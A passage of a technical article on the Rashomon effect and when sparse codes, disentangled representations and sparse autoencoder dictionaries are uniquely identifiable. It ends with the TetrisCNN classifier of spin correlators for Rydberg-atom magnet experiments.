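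Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the starting weights. He found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, each giving a different picture of the data. A sparsity penalty discards less important variables, and Breiman warned that doing so makes this problem worse. If an analyst cuts 15 variables to four, a slight change in the data may well lead to a different four.

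Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, study why so many datasets have this property. They define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class whose error is within some tolerance of the lowest. A short calculation shows how noise can enlarge it. Suppose each yes/no label flips with probability $\rho$. A model that used to be wrong with probability $e$ is now wrong with probability

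$$\rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,e$$

The differences between models' error rates are therefore multiplied by $1 - 2\rho$. With 20% of labels flipped, error rates of 10% and 15% become 26% and 29%, so the gap falls from five percentage points to three. If the tolerance is four points, the second model enters the Rashomon set only after the labels are flipped.

Their main argument is less direct and depends on how an analyst responds to label noise. Noise makes measured error rates more variable, so models that look good in training do worse on new data. An analyst who notices this in validation switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower decision trees. A larger fraction of the models in that class are close to the best one. Semenova and colleagues confirmed this last step on 19 datasets. They also added up to 25% label noise to 12 datasets, and the number of near-optimal decision trees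 rose on average.

These results are mostly experimental and use a loss that scores each prediction only as right or wrong. With some other losses, a single misclassified outlier could determine which models count as good. Neural classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, which also penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the results may not apply directly to them.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) that a large Rashomon set, the set of good models, probably contains a simple one. Their argument requires that the set fill a large region of the space of possible models and that simple models lie close to most complex ones. The second condition matters because a simple class that can't approximate the complex one may have no good members.

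Experience with noisy tables of data fits the argument. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, describes predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City from trouble tickets and electrical records, some dating from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. But she expects the effect to be weaker where the input fully determines the answer. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that cases with very small Rashomon sets are easy to construct.

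### Whether the simple model is the true one

A simple, accurate model is weak evidence that the world is simple. By the argument above, noisy data would probably allow such a model even if a complicated process had generated them.

Suppose an outcome equals $x_1 + 0.2\,x_2$ plus noise, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and have variance 1. Leaving out $x_2$ adds 0.04 to the mean squared error. If the noise has variance 1, the error rises by only 4%, and a model with $x_1$ alone predicts almost as well as the true one. If the noise has variance 0.01, the error becomes five times as large, and the simpler model is clearly worse. $x_2$ is a real cause in both cases, but the amount of noise determines whether leaving it out is noticeable.

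Rudin also accepts the sceptical part of this argument, that if many models fit equally well, an analyst can't tell which one generated the data. She recommends simple models because people can check and use them, and she suggests other methods for finding causes.

Cybiński and colleagues found that many different internal representations classified their snapshots about equally well. They describe the penalty as selecting a particularly simple set of descriptors from these, though not a unique one. They build their classifier on the prior belief that physical laws are often simple, which is a reasonable basis for giving a simple model more credit in physics than in, say, medicine. But the support for the selected descriptors then comes partly from that belief, and the classifier's accuracy can't count as separate evidence for it.

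A strong enough penalty could select the same descriptors in every run. The result would be reproducible, but the runs might agree only because they all used the same definition of "simple".

Noise is also a poor explanation for why sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds learn different features. A language model produces the same activations each time it processes the same text, apart from rounding. The differences that Paulo and Belrose found must have other causes, such as the freedom to rotate, split or recombine features.

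### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

A representation is disentangled if changing any one of the factors that generated the data changes only one coordinate of the representation. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

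The theorem applies to two or more independent factors $z$ whose joint distribution has a density. For any such $z$, there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$. If one decoder turns $z$ into the data, a second decoder can take $f(z)$, undo $f$ and apply the first decoder, which produces data with the same distribution. A representation that is disentangled with respect to $z$ is entangled with respect to $f(z)$, and no amount of unlabelled data is enough to identify which set of factors is the real one.

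For Gaussian factors with equal variance, $f$ can be a rotation, as in the example above. The theorem also covers distributions that change when rotated. For example, if two independent factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can convert each to the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back to percentiles. Factors of 0.50 and 0.84 become Gaussian values of 0 and 1, which rotate to −0.71 and 0.71 and convert back to 0.24 and 0.76. The new factors are also independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both of the old ones.

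Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods do better in practice than the theorem guarantees. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven image datasets with known factors, using six training objectives, six penalty strengths for each and 50 seeds. They scored each model on six measures of disentanglement. The choice of objective explained 37% of the variation in scores on average, and the objective and penalty strength together explained 59%. The seed accounted for the rest, and its effect was large enough that runs with bad settings often outscored runs with good ones.

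The lucky runs are hard to identify without knowing the true factors. Reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels showed no consistent relationship with disentanglement. Settings chosen using the true factors did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time when only the seed changed, and 59.3% of the time on a different dataset.

The experiment gives little direct evidence about L1, because variational autoencoders normally use a KL penalty towards independent Gaussians, which favours no particular rotation. Real data may also have structure that the theorem ignores. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this structure could lead some models to the right factors in practice.

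The theorem still applies with an L1 penalty, because $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and therefore the same average penalty. This holds even for factors that are usually close to zero, as long as they have a density. Factors that are often exactly zero have no density, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them.

Sparse autoencoders avoid the theorem's construction by combining sparsity with a linear decoder. The decoder can only add up fixed directions, so it can't undo a curved map such as the one for evenly spread factors. The hidden code could still mix features linearly, but sparsity can rule out those mixtures if the features are rarely active together. Locatello and colleagues note that independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, also depends on such restrictions. It can recover independent, non-Gaussian sources from linear mixtures, but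 similar guarantees generally fail for nonlinear mixtures. In an autoencoder for a language model, sparsity and linearity are both assumptions about the language model. The autoencoder will return a dictionary even if the model's activations aren't sums of a few directions.

The labels used to train a small supervised bottleneck usually give only the answer to the task, such as which phase a snapshot belongs to, and not the values of the descriptors. If the layers after the bottleneck are flexible, they can undo a curved map of the descriptors, so the designer has to limit what the hidden units can compute. In TetrisCNN, each branch can output only a constant plus a weighted sum of the spin correlations that fit inside its pattern. This rules out most curved maps, but a larger branch can still mix several correlations.

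Even a fixed dictionary can allow more than one sparse code. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, every sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. For example, suppose the dictionary contains the horizontal direction $(1, 0)$, the vertical direction $(0, 1)$ and the diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the input is $(2, 1)$. Activations of 2 on the horizontal and 1 on the vertical reconstruct it exactly. So do activations of 1 on the horizontal and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ on the diagonal. Each code has two active latents, so a limit of two allows both. The L1 penalty is lower for the second code (2.41 against 3), even if the horizontal and vertical directions generated the input. Uniqueness theorems rule out such alternatives by limiting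 how similar the dictionary's directions can be and how many can be active at once.

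## Conditions under which the sparse solution is unique

For a known dictionary, the limits on how similar its elements can be and how many latents can be active can be stated exactly. When training must also learn the dictionary, the data must contain enough different combinations of active latents.

### Spark and coherence

Suppose the dictionary is known, and its directions are the columns of a matrix $D$. The spark of $D$ is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. The dictionary at the end of the last section has a horizontal, a vertical and a diagonal direction. No two of these are linearly dependent, but the horizontal plus the vertical minus $\sqrt{2}$ times the diagonal is zero, so the spark is 3.

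Donoho and Elad showed in 2003 that if a code reconstructs an input exactly with fewer than spark/2 active latents, every other exact code has more. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives a short proof. If two different codes $z$ and $z'$ both reconstruct the input exactly, then $D(z - z') = 0$, so $z - z'$ has at least as many non-zero entries as the spark. The two codes together must have at least that many active latents, so if one has fewer than half the spark, the other must have more than half.

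With a spark of 3, the theorem covers only codes with one active latent. The input $(2, 2)$ has such a code, with an activation of about 2.83 on the diagonal latent, and every other exact code needs at least two latents. The input $(2, 1)$ has no one-latent code. It has two different codes with two positive activations, and a third two-latent code if activations can be negative.

If the columns of $D$ are random vectors in $n$ dimensions, the spark is almost certainly $n + 1$, so any code with $n/2$ or fewer active latents is unique. For activations with 768 dimensions, that allows up to 384 active latents. But a trained dictionary isn't random, and finding its spark means searching through combinations of columns, which is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code.

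Mutual coherence is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine, $\mu$, between any two different columns, and it puts a floor under the spark. In any weighted sum that cancels, the other columns must offset the one with the largest weight, and each can offset at most a fraction $\mu$ of it. At least $1/\mu$ other columns are therefore necessary, so the spark is at least $1 + 1/\mu$. A code is the unique sparsest one if

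$$\lVert z \rVert_0 < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. Under the same condition, the exact code with the lowest L1 norm is also the sparsest. This is the main mathematical justification for using L1 in place of a count of active latents.

The condition is too strict for most sparse autoencoders. Bruckstein and colleagues note that $m$ directions in $n$ dimensions have a coherence of at least $\sqrt{(m-n)/(n(m-1))}$. Nelson and colleagues trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on 768-dimensional activations from the language model Pythia-160M. For those sizes, the lowest possible coherence is about 0.033, so the condition guarantees uniqueness for at most 15 active latents, and they used 40. A single pair of directions with a cosine of 0.5 would reduce that limit to one. A code that fails the condition may still be unique,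 because coherence reflects only the most closely aligned pair of directions.

These results also assume exact reconstruction. The restricted isometry property allows for error by requiring $D$ to roughly preserve the length of every sparse code:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

Suppose this holds with $\delta < 1$ for all codes with up to $2k$ active latents. If two codes with $k$ active latents each reconstruct an input to within a distance $\epsilon$, their reconstructions are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, so the codes are at most $2\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ apart. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is at most about 0.28. Small reconstruction errors therefore allow only small differences between the codes. But the property is hard to verify because it covers every combination of latents, and there are more than $10^{96}$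 ways to choose 40 latents from 4,096.

### Correlated predictors

The lasso is the simplest version of the selection problem that a supervised bottleneck has to solve. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, ask when it selects exactly the predictors with non-zero true coefficients as the amount of data grows. Apart from a technicality, the answer is that it does so if and only if the irrepresentable condition holds:

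$$\left| C_{21}\, C_{11}^{-1}\, \text{sign}(\beta_1) \right| < 1$$

Here $C_{11}$ contains the correlations among the relevant predictors, $C_{21}$ contains those between the irrelevant and relevant predictors, and $\beta_1$ contains the true non-zero coefficients. The inequality must hold for each irrelevant predictor. We can check one by regressing it on the relevant predictors, reversing the sign of each coefficient whose counterpart in $\beta_1$ is negative, and then adding up all the coefficients. The total must lie between −1 and 1.

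Suppose the output depends on two independent predictors, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both with variance 1 and positive coefficients. A third predictor has no effect of its own but equals $0.6x_1 + 0.6x_2$ plus noise. Its weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to 1.2, so the condition fails, even though its correlation with each of them is only 0.6.

The balance condition from the section on switching units off explains why. With unlimited data and a half-squared error, the lasso shrinks both true coefficients by $\lambda$, so the prediction is too small by $\lambda x_1 + \lambda x_2$. This shortfall gives the third predictor a task gradient of $0.6\lambda + 0.6\lambda = 1.2\lambda$, which exceeds the penalty of $\lambda$, so its coefficient moves away from zero. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the shortfall and the penalty by the same factor, so no penalty strength solves the problem. If $x_2$ had a negative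 coefficient, the two terms would cancel and the third predictor's coefficient would stay at zero.

If only one predictor is relevant and it has the same variance as the irrelevant one, the total is the correlation between the two. The condition then fails only for perfect duplicates such as the two thermometers. A correlation of 0.99 satisfies it, but by such a small margin that the lasso may need far more data to select the right predictor.

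Unequal penalties change which irrelevant predictors the lasso admits. Suppose the true predictor has a penalty strength of $100\lambda$ and an irrelevant one has a strength of $\lambda$. Shrinkage leaves $100\lambda$ times the true predictor unexplained, so any such irrelevant predictor whose correlation with the true one is above 0.01 enters the model. The penalties on TetrisCNN's two-spin and three-spin branches differ by this factor. Its branches learn what to compute, so the lasso theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but a similar unexplained remainder could activate a lightly penalized branch that merely correlates with a heavily penalized true descriptor. If the lightly penalized descriptor is the true one, the unequal penalties help keep out heavily penalized descriptors that correlate with it.

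Analysts can only partly check the irrepresentable condition on real data, because they can measure every correlation but don't know which predictors are relevant or what signs their coefficients have. Zhao and Yu point out that the condition would therefore have to hold for every possible combination of relevant predictors and signs. They also give simpler requirements that guarantee it, such as sufficiently low correlations.

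### Learning the dictionary as well

If the dictionary is unknown, no amount of data determines its order or scale. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that everything else can be unique. They assume that each data point is $A a$, where $A$ is the true dictionary of $m$ directions and $a$ has at most $k$ non-zero entries. They also assume that no two different codes with $k$ or fewer active latents produce the same data point, which requires the spark of $A$ to exceed $2k$. There is then a set of

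$$N = k \binom{m}{k}^2$$

suitably chosen codes for which the data determine both the dictionary and the codes. Any other dictionary of $m$ directions that reconstructs the same data exactly with $k$ active latents must be the same up to order and scale.

For $m = 16$ and $k = 3$, there are 560 ways to choose the active latents, so $N$ is $3 \times 560^2 = 940{,}800$. The proof uses 1,680 samples for each combination, three times the 560 combinations available to a rival dictionary. For each true combination, at least three samples must then use the same combination in the rival dictionary. Three samples in general position span the same three-dimensional space as the three true directions, so the rival's three directions must span it too. Once all 560 spaces match, their intersections determine the individual directions. With two active latents, for example, the plane spanned by directions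 1 and 2 meets the plane spanned by directions 1 and 3 only along direction 1.

Far fewer samples are enough if they are random. Hillar and Sommer show that, for a given dictionary, four random codes for each combination, or 2,240 in total, are enough with probability one. If the combinations are also random, 44,800 samples are enough with a probability of at least 95%. All these numbers are sufficient conditions, so smaller datasets might also determine the dictionary.

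Even the random version needs too many samples to be practical at the scale of a language model. With 4,096 latents and 40 active at once, it needs 41 samples per combination instead of four, or about $10^{98}$ in total. Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens. Almost none of the combinations will ever appear in any text, so a guarantee that requires all of them can't apply.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to TopK autoencoders. The TopK rule enforces the limit on active latents, and researchers can measure the reconstruction error. They can also check the spark condition approximately by decoding a sparse code and encoding the result. If this always returns the original code, two different codes can't have the same reconstruction. But researchers can't tell whether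 the data contain the required set of true codes, because those codes are what they are trying to find. Song and colleagues therefore treat agreement between runs on real activations as evidence of consistency, without a formal guarantee.

The theorem also requires the rival dictionary to have as many directions as the true one. For a language model, nobody knows that number.

### Theorems for sparse autoencoders

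Nelson and colleagues replace the requirement on every combination with conditions on only the combinations that occur. Their ambiguity theorem, illustrated in the last section, uses a dictionary whose directions all lie in an only $k$-dimensional space. This construction proves that two runs can learn the same dictionary and still encode inputs differently, but it doesn't show that trained dictionaries have this structure. Nelson and colleagues therefore also look for a condition that rules out the ambiguity.

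This condition is an approximate form of restricted isometry. For two inputs, take all the latents that are active on either one, and call this set $S$. Let $G_S$ be the matrix of inner products between their directions. If the directions are perpendicular, every eigenvalue of $G_S$ is 1. The theorem limits how far any eigenvalue can be from 1, and researchers can measure the average squared deviation:

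$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_i (\lambda_i - 1)^2$$

In this formula, $\lambda_i$ is an eigenvalue, not a penalty strength. Two directions with cosine $c$ have eigenvalues of $1 + c$ and $1 - c$, so the score is $c^2$, which is 0.5 for the horizontal and diagonal directions. Because the score is an average, it can be low even if a few sets have eigenvalues far from 1.

The near-uniqueness theorem compares two autoencoders that both satisfy the condition and reconstruct almost every input well. It also requires that each latent is sometimes the only one two inputs share, and that no two latents always occur together. The two autoencoders then have nearly the same directions and activations, up to order and sign, and any difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. In practice, the error isn't close to zero. The paper's standard TopK autoencoder on Pythia-160M had a squared error of about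 0.17 on inputs of length one.

The theorem also requires the activations of any set of latents to vary enough. Nelson and colleagues first assumed that each set had one batch of $k$ sufficiently different codes. They found that this was too weak when they formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proof needs $k$ varied samples that share a set of latents in both autoencoders, but the second autoencoder might assign the samples in the batch to different sets. The theorem holds under their corrected assumption, that the codes spread over a region with non-zero volume.

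Nelson and colleagues emphasise that the theorem is about agreement between runs. It doesn't guarantee that the shared dictionary contains the language model's true features, or that the codes stay unique on a different kind of text.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a sparse autoencoder recovers the true features. In its model, the features are independent and non-negative, each is zero with probability $S$, and a matrix compresses them into fewer dimensions. The autoencoder has no biases or L1 penalty and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. The paper shows that using the true feature directions as weights minimises the reconstruction error when the directions of features that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, although the activations can still be wrong.

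In one example, three features have values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, while the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension, so the input is $(0.5, 0.2)$. The autoencoder's activations are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. They reconstruct the input perfectly, but the second feature, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third is missing. An L1 penalty wouldn't help, because the wrong code has an L1 norm of 0.7, lower than the true code's 2.3.

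As $S$ approaches 1, this problem disappears because at most one feature is active on almost every input. Cui and colleagues prove that, in this limit, the best autoencoder recovers the true features, and that it is unique if it has exactly as many latents as there are features. Their proof no longer requires the feature directions to form opposite pairs or polygons, but no two directions can have a positive inner product. At most $2n$ directions in $n$ dimensions can satisfy this condition. For 768-dimensional activations, the maximum is 1,536, fewer than half the 4,096 latents in the Pythia autoencoders. Researchers can't measure $S$ or the true directions in a language model, but autoencoders with dozens of active latents per input are far from the one-feature limit.

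*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) models each data point as a non-negative combination of a few features, without assuming that the number of features is known. The features' directions must be nearly perpendicular, and a feature's average strength when present can't be too small. Under these conditions, the data determine the features' directions almost exactly, except that another dictionary can split one feature into several latents whose weighted sum points in the original direction. The smallest dictionary that meets the conditions is therefore nearly unique.

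The most demanding assumption limits how often features occur together. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be much smaller than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the number of features. With 10,000 features, this share must be well below 1%. A single frequent pair breaks the condition, and such pairs seem hard to avoid in language, for example a feature for Python code and one for indented lines. Researchers can measure how often learned latents occur together, but this may not reflect how often the true features do, since one latent can represent a pair of them.

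All these recovery theorems assume that a few features generated each data point. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) drops this assumption and studies what an optimal dictionary must look like for any data. This is useful for language models, whose activations may not be sparse sums of features. The results apply to plain dictionary learning and don't account for an autoencoder's encoder.

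### Recovering latents from labels

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study supervised networks. Hidden variables $z$ generate an input through an unknown, invertible, possibly nonlinear function. A softmax turns weighted sums of these variables into label probabilities. The network computes $m$ activations from the input and predicts the label from weighted sums of those activations.

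Let $n'$ be the number of independent weighted sums of $z$ that affect the labels. If $m$ is at least $n'$, then in every network with the lowest possible loss, the part of the activations that affects the prediction is a linear function of $z$. The rest can be arbitrary. If $m$ is smaller than $n'$, the best network is generally nonlinear, and the variables can't be recovered even as linear mixtures.

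A linear mixture still leaves the rotation problem. Zhou and Klindt give two ways to solve it. One applies when $m$ equals both $n'$ and the number of hidden variables, and those variables are non-negative, with exponential distributions that depend on the label. If the activations are also non-negative, with a fixed variance and the smallest possible mean square, each unit encodes exactly one variable.

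Suppose two independent variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each have mean 1 and variance 1. A unit that encodes one of them has a mean square of 2. A unit that encodes $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ also has variance 1, but its mean is 1.41, so its mean square is 3. Mixing therefore raises a squared penalty, which separates the variables here because they are non-negative and the variance is fixed.

The second way requires sparse variables. If at most $k$ are non-zero at once, and the weighted sums that affect the labels form a matrix with a spark above $2k$, the trained network preserves enough information to determine every variable, and finding a sparse code for its activations recovers them. This result supports training a sparse autoencoder on another network's activations, but it depends on properties of the labels and hidden variables that researchers can't inspect in a language model.

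With $L$ labels, $n'$ is at most $L - 1$, because label probabilities depend only on differences between scores. A classifier that distinguishes two phases of matter therefore gives information about only one weighted sum of the hidden variables, and its labels can't separate the variables in that sum, however accurate it is. If there are more variables than $n'$, the spark condition requires at least $2k + 1$ labels. This limit matters much less for language models, which predict the next token from a vocabulary of many thousands.

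### Sparsity in the map from latents to data

In a nonlinear model, sparsity can make the latents unique even if every latent is always active. The connections between latents and measurements have to be sparse instead, so that each measurement depends on only a few latents.

Suppose measurement $x_1$ depends only on $s_1$, $x_2$ only on $s_2$, and $x_3$ on both, for a total of four dependencies. The last section described a rival code, $(s_1,\ s_2 + s_1^3)$, that a flexible decoder can undo. To compute $x_2$ from this code, the decoder has to subtract the cube of the first latent from the second, so $x_2$ now depends on both latents. This raises the total to five, so selecting the code with fewer dependencies rules out the rival. If $x_2$ had depended on both sources from the start, both codes would have had five dependencies, and the count could not have been used to choose between them.

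*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) proves a general result of this kind. It represents the dependencies by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every measurement with respect to every latent, and counts its nonzero entries. The learned model must reproduce the data distribution and have no more nonzero entries than the true model. The theorem then identifies the latents in a weaker sense, based on sets of latents, which doesn't always separate each latent from the others.

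The theorem's assumptions are almost the reverse of those for sparse activations. The latents must have a positive probability density everywhere, so they can't be exactly zero on most inputs. The decoder's derivatives must also vary enough from one input to another. A linear decoder doesn't meet this condition if any measurement depends on two or more latents, because its derivatives are the same everywhere. The theorem therefore doesn't cover ordinary sparse autoencoders, whose decoders are linear and whose decoder directions usually affect most dimensions of the reconstruction.

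Researchers can compare a learned model's output with the data, but they can't confirm that the model has no more dependencies than the true process, because they can count only the model's dependencies.

### Whether training reaches the unique solution

Most of these theorems describe a solution that reconstructs the data almost perfectly or has the lowest possible loss, but they don't guarantee that gradient descent will find it. Two training runs can therefore end with different dictionaries even when the best dictionary is unique.

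Song and colleagues, for example, generated 50,000 samples from 16 features, with three active at a time, more than the 44,800 that Hillar and Sommer's random version requires. TopK autoencoders came close to the true dictionary, but a standard autoencoder with a sparsity penalty recovered it much less well from the same data.

The encoder can be another obstacle. Nelson and colleagues found that, on synthetic data, a step-by-step search with the learned dictionaries gave much more consistent codes than the autoencoders' usual one-pass encoder. A more flexible encoder nearly solved the problem on this data. On Pythia-160M, the flexible encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs but also the least consistent dictionaries, which they attribute to optimisation difficulties.

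Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified training algorithm succeeds. It moves each latent's weights along the gradient and then rescales them to length one. In addition to their earlier conditions, they assume that the true directions are random, that features occur about equally often and that each latent has a fixed negative bias within a certain range. They also make the autoencoder's output so small that the latents don't affect one another during training. With high probability, each true feature has at least one latent closely aligned with it after a fixed number of steps.

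Because the latents learn independently, many can learn the same feature, so the autoencoder has to be very wide. Even in the most favourable case, the theorem requires roughly $n^{1.5}$ latents for $n$ features, or about a million for 10,000 features. In simulations where the latents did interact, far fewer were enough, because once one latent had learned a feature, the others were less likely to learn it again. The proof doesn't cover interacting latents, and it guarantees only that every feature has a matching latent, so some latents may match no feature.

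## A physics classifier whose hidden units have known meanings

The uniqueness theorems depend on assumptions that researchers can rarely check in a trained network. TetrisCNN instead restricts each hidden unit in advance to a calculation that physicists can already interpret, so the penalty only selects among these units. Cybiński, Enouen and colleagues tested a first version on simulated data in *Speak so a physicist can understand you!* (2024). In September 2026, Cybiński and colleagues applied a revised version to real experiments.

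### Two quantum magnets and their labels

Both experiments use rubidium atoms held in a grid by lasers. Each atom acts as a spin, a variable with two possible values, +1 and −1. A snapshot records one value for every atom, measured along a direction, or basis, that the experimenters choose. This section uses two bases, Z and X, which are at right angles. Measuring destroys the quantum state, so X and Z snapshots come from separate runs.

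The Ising data come from *Programmable quantum simulation of 2D antiferromagnets with hundreds of Rydberg atoms* (Scholl, Schuler and colleagues, 2020). TetrisCNN uses the data from their 8 × 8 array, measured in the Z basis. All the atoms start in the same state, and over about six microseconds the lasers drive them towards antiferromagnetic order, a checkerboard pattern in which neighbours have opposite values.

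The XY data come from *Continuous Symmetry Breaking in a Two-dimensional Rydberg Array* (Chen, Bornet and colleagues, 2022). A 6 × 7 array starts as a checkerboard in the Z basis. As the experimenters weaken the field that maintains the checkerboard, the spins begin to align with one another in the plane perpendicular to Z, forming an XY ferromagnet.

The snapshots had no labels for training a classifier, so Cybiński and colleagues first ran five methods for finding an abrupt change in unlabelled data. For the Ising data, four of them placed the change at about 1.1 microseconds, and the fifth gave a compatible but wider range. For the XY data, all five agreed on 0.625 microseconds. Two of the methods used TetrisCNN itself as their network, but the other three didn't, so the agreement isn't circular. The classifier was then trained on 70% of the snapshots to tell whether each came from before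 or after the change. The accuracies below are for the other 30%. They may be slightly optimistic, because those snapshots were also used to decide when to stop training.

### Why a branch computes a sum of correlators

A spin correlator measures how often the spins in some small pattern agree. It is the product of the spins in the pattern, averaged over every place the pattern fits on the lattice. For a single site, the correlator is the magnetisation, or average spin. For two adjacent sites, it is +1 if all neighbours agree and −1 for a perfect checkerboard.

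Each TetrisCNN branch processes one pattern. At each position, it computes 32 weighted sums of the spins in the pattern, passes each through a ReLU and combines the results into one number. It then averages this number over all positions. Although the ReLU is nonlinear, the branch's output is always a constant plus a weighted sum of correlators.

This works because spins have only two values. Two spins $s_1$ and $s_2$ have four possible combinations, so four numbers completely describe any function of them. The expression

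$$f(s_1, s_2) = c_0 + c_1 s_1 + c_2 s_2 + c_{12}\, s_1 s_2$$

has four coefficients, and one can always choose them to match those four numbers. Higher powers add nothing, because $s^2 = 1$. For example,

$$\text{ReLU}(s_1 + s_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + s_1 + s_2 + s_1 s_2)$$

Both sides equal 2 when both spins are +1 and zero otherwise. Averaging over the lattice turns $s_1$ and $s_2$ each into the magnetisation $m$, and $s_1 s_2$ into the correlator $C$ of adjacent spins, which gives $\tfrac{1}{2} + m + \tfrac{1}{2}C$. A pattern of $p$ spins has $2^p$ combinations of values and $2^p$ possible products, counting the constant, so the same argument applies to any pattern.

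An 8 × 8 lattice has 64 sites but, because of its edges, only 56 horizontal pairs. The one-spin terms in a pair branch therefore leave out some edge sites and differ slightly from the magnetisation.

Wetzel and Scherzer introduced the argument for single spins and adjacent pairs in *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters* (2017). They trained a separate network for each window size on simulated Ising ferromagnets. The network with a one-spin window classified phases by the magnetisation, the textbook order parameter. The network with a two-spin window used the average product of neighbours, which is the energy per spin with its sign reversed. Its validation loss was about 0.0000001, against 0.19 for the one-spin network. Even in this simple case, the energy was more useful than the order parameter for classifying single snapshots.

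Cybiński and colleagues extended the result to patterns of any shape and put all candidate patterns into one network. A linear regression of a branch's output on the correlators inside its pattern recovers the coefficients. The regression becomes computationally demanding for large patterns, because a 3 × 3 window contains 400 distinct subpatterns and a 4 × 4 window contains 57,856.

### The five branches and their penalties

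The main experiments use every pattern that fits in a 2 × 2 square, treating rotated copies as the same pattern. This gives five branches. If a pattern has $|P_k|$ spins, its penalty strength is

$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{\min}^{\,1-\alpha_k}\;\lambda_{\max}^{\,\alpha_k}, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{|P_k| - 1}{3}$$

With $\lambda_{\min} = 0.001$ and $\lambda_{\max} = 1{,}000$, each additional spin multiplies the penalty by 100. The last column shows the much smaller penalties for $\lambda_{\max} = 0.1$.

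| Pattern | Spins | $\alpha_k$ | Main penalty | Penalty if $\lambda_{\max} = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single site | 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Adjacent pair | 2 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Diagonal pair | 2 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| L-shape | 3 | 2/3 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Square | 4 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

This formula reflects the designers' idea of simplicity. A descriptor counts as simple if it multiplies few spins, so a diagonal pair is as simple as an adjacent one, although its spins are farther apart. In the 2024 version, the penalty instead increased with a pattern's position in a list the user wrote. For some magnets, counting spins seems a poor guide to simplicity. In Ising gauge theory, for example, one of the systems simulated in the 2024 paper, the energy itself is a sum of products of four spins.

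### Which branches survived

On the Ising data, only the single-site branch survived, and the classifier reached an accuracy of 99.14%. The branch's output is −4.626 times the Z magnetisation, plus 0.954. The label changes at an output of −0.837, which corresponds to a magnetisation of 0.387, so the classifier labels a snapshot as early if at least 45 of the 64 atoms are still in their starting state.

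On the XY data, three branches survived, and the classifier reached 93.54% accuracy. The single-site branch computes the X magnetisation, $C_X$. The pair branches mainly compute two Z correlators, one for adjacent spins ($C_{\text{adj}}$) and one for diagonal neighbours ($C_{\text{diag}}$). In each case, the main correlator explains at least 97% of the variance in the branch's output.

The layers after the bottleneck can combine these three numbers in any way. To see what they do, Cybiński and colleagues fitted a polynomial to the classifier's decisions and found that a quadratic boundary was enough:

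$$0.68\,C_X^2 + 0.21\,C_X + C_{\text{adj}} - 0.81\,C_{\text{diag}} + 0.35 = 0$$

They give its agreement with the classifier as 99.84% in the main text and 98.30% in an appendix.

A perfect checkerboard has $C_{\text{adj}} = -1$ and $C_{\text{diag}} = 1$. If $C_X$ is zero, the left side is −1.46, well within the early range. As the checkerboard fades, both Z correlators approach zero and the left side rises toward 0.35, in the late range. The label changes when both correlators have shrunk to about 0.19 in magnitude.

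The squared term makes physical sense because an XY ferromagnet can point in any direction in its plane. Its X magnetisation is positive in some snapshots and negative in others, so the average stays near zero while the average square grows. For this reason, the order parameter that Chen and colleagues use is essentially the variance of the X magnetisation. Squaring also gives the classifier information that no single branch has, because $C_X^2$ is an average over all pairs of spins, however far apart.

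Because of the rescaling loophole, small activations alone don't prove that the other two branches are unused. The fitted boundary is better evidence that they matter little, because it uses only the three surviving branches and still reproduces nearly all of the classifier's decisions.

### Repeating the training

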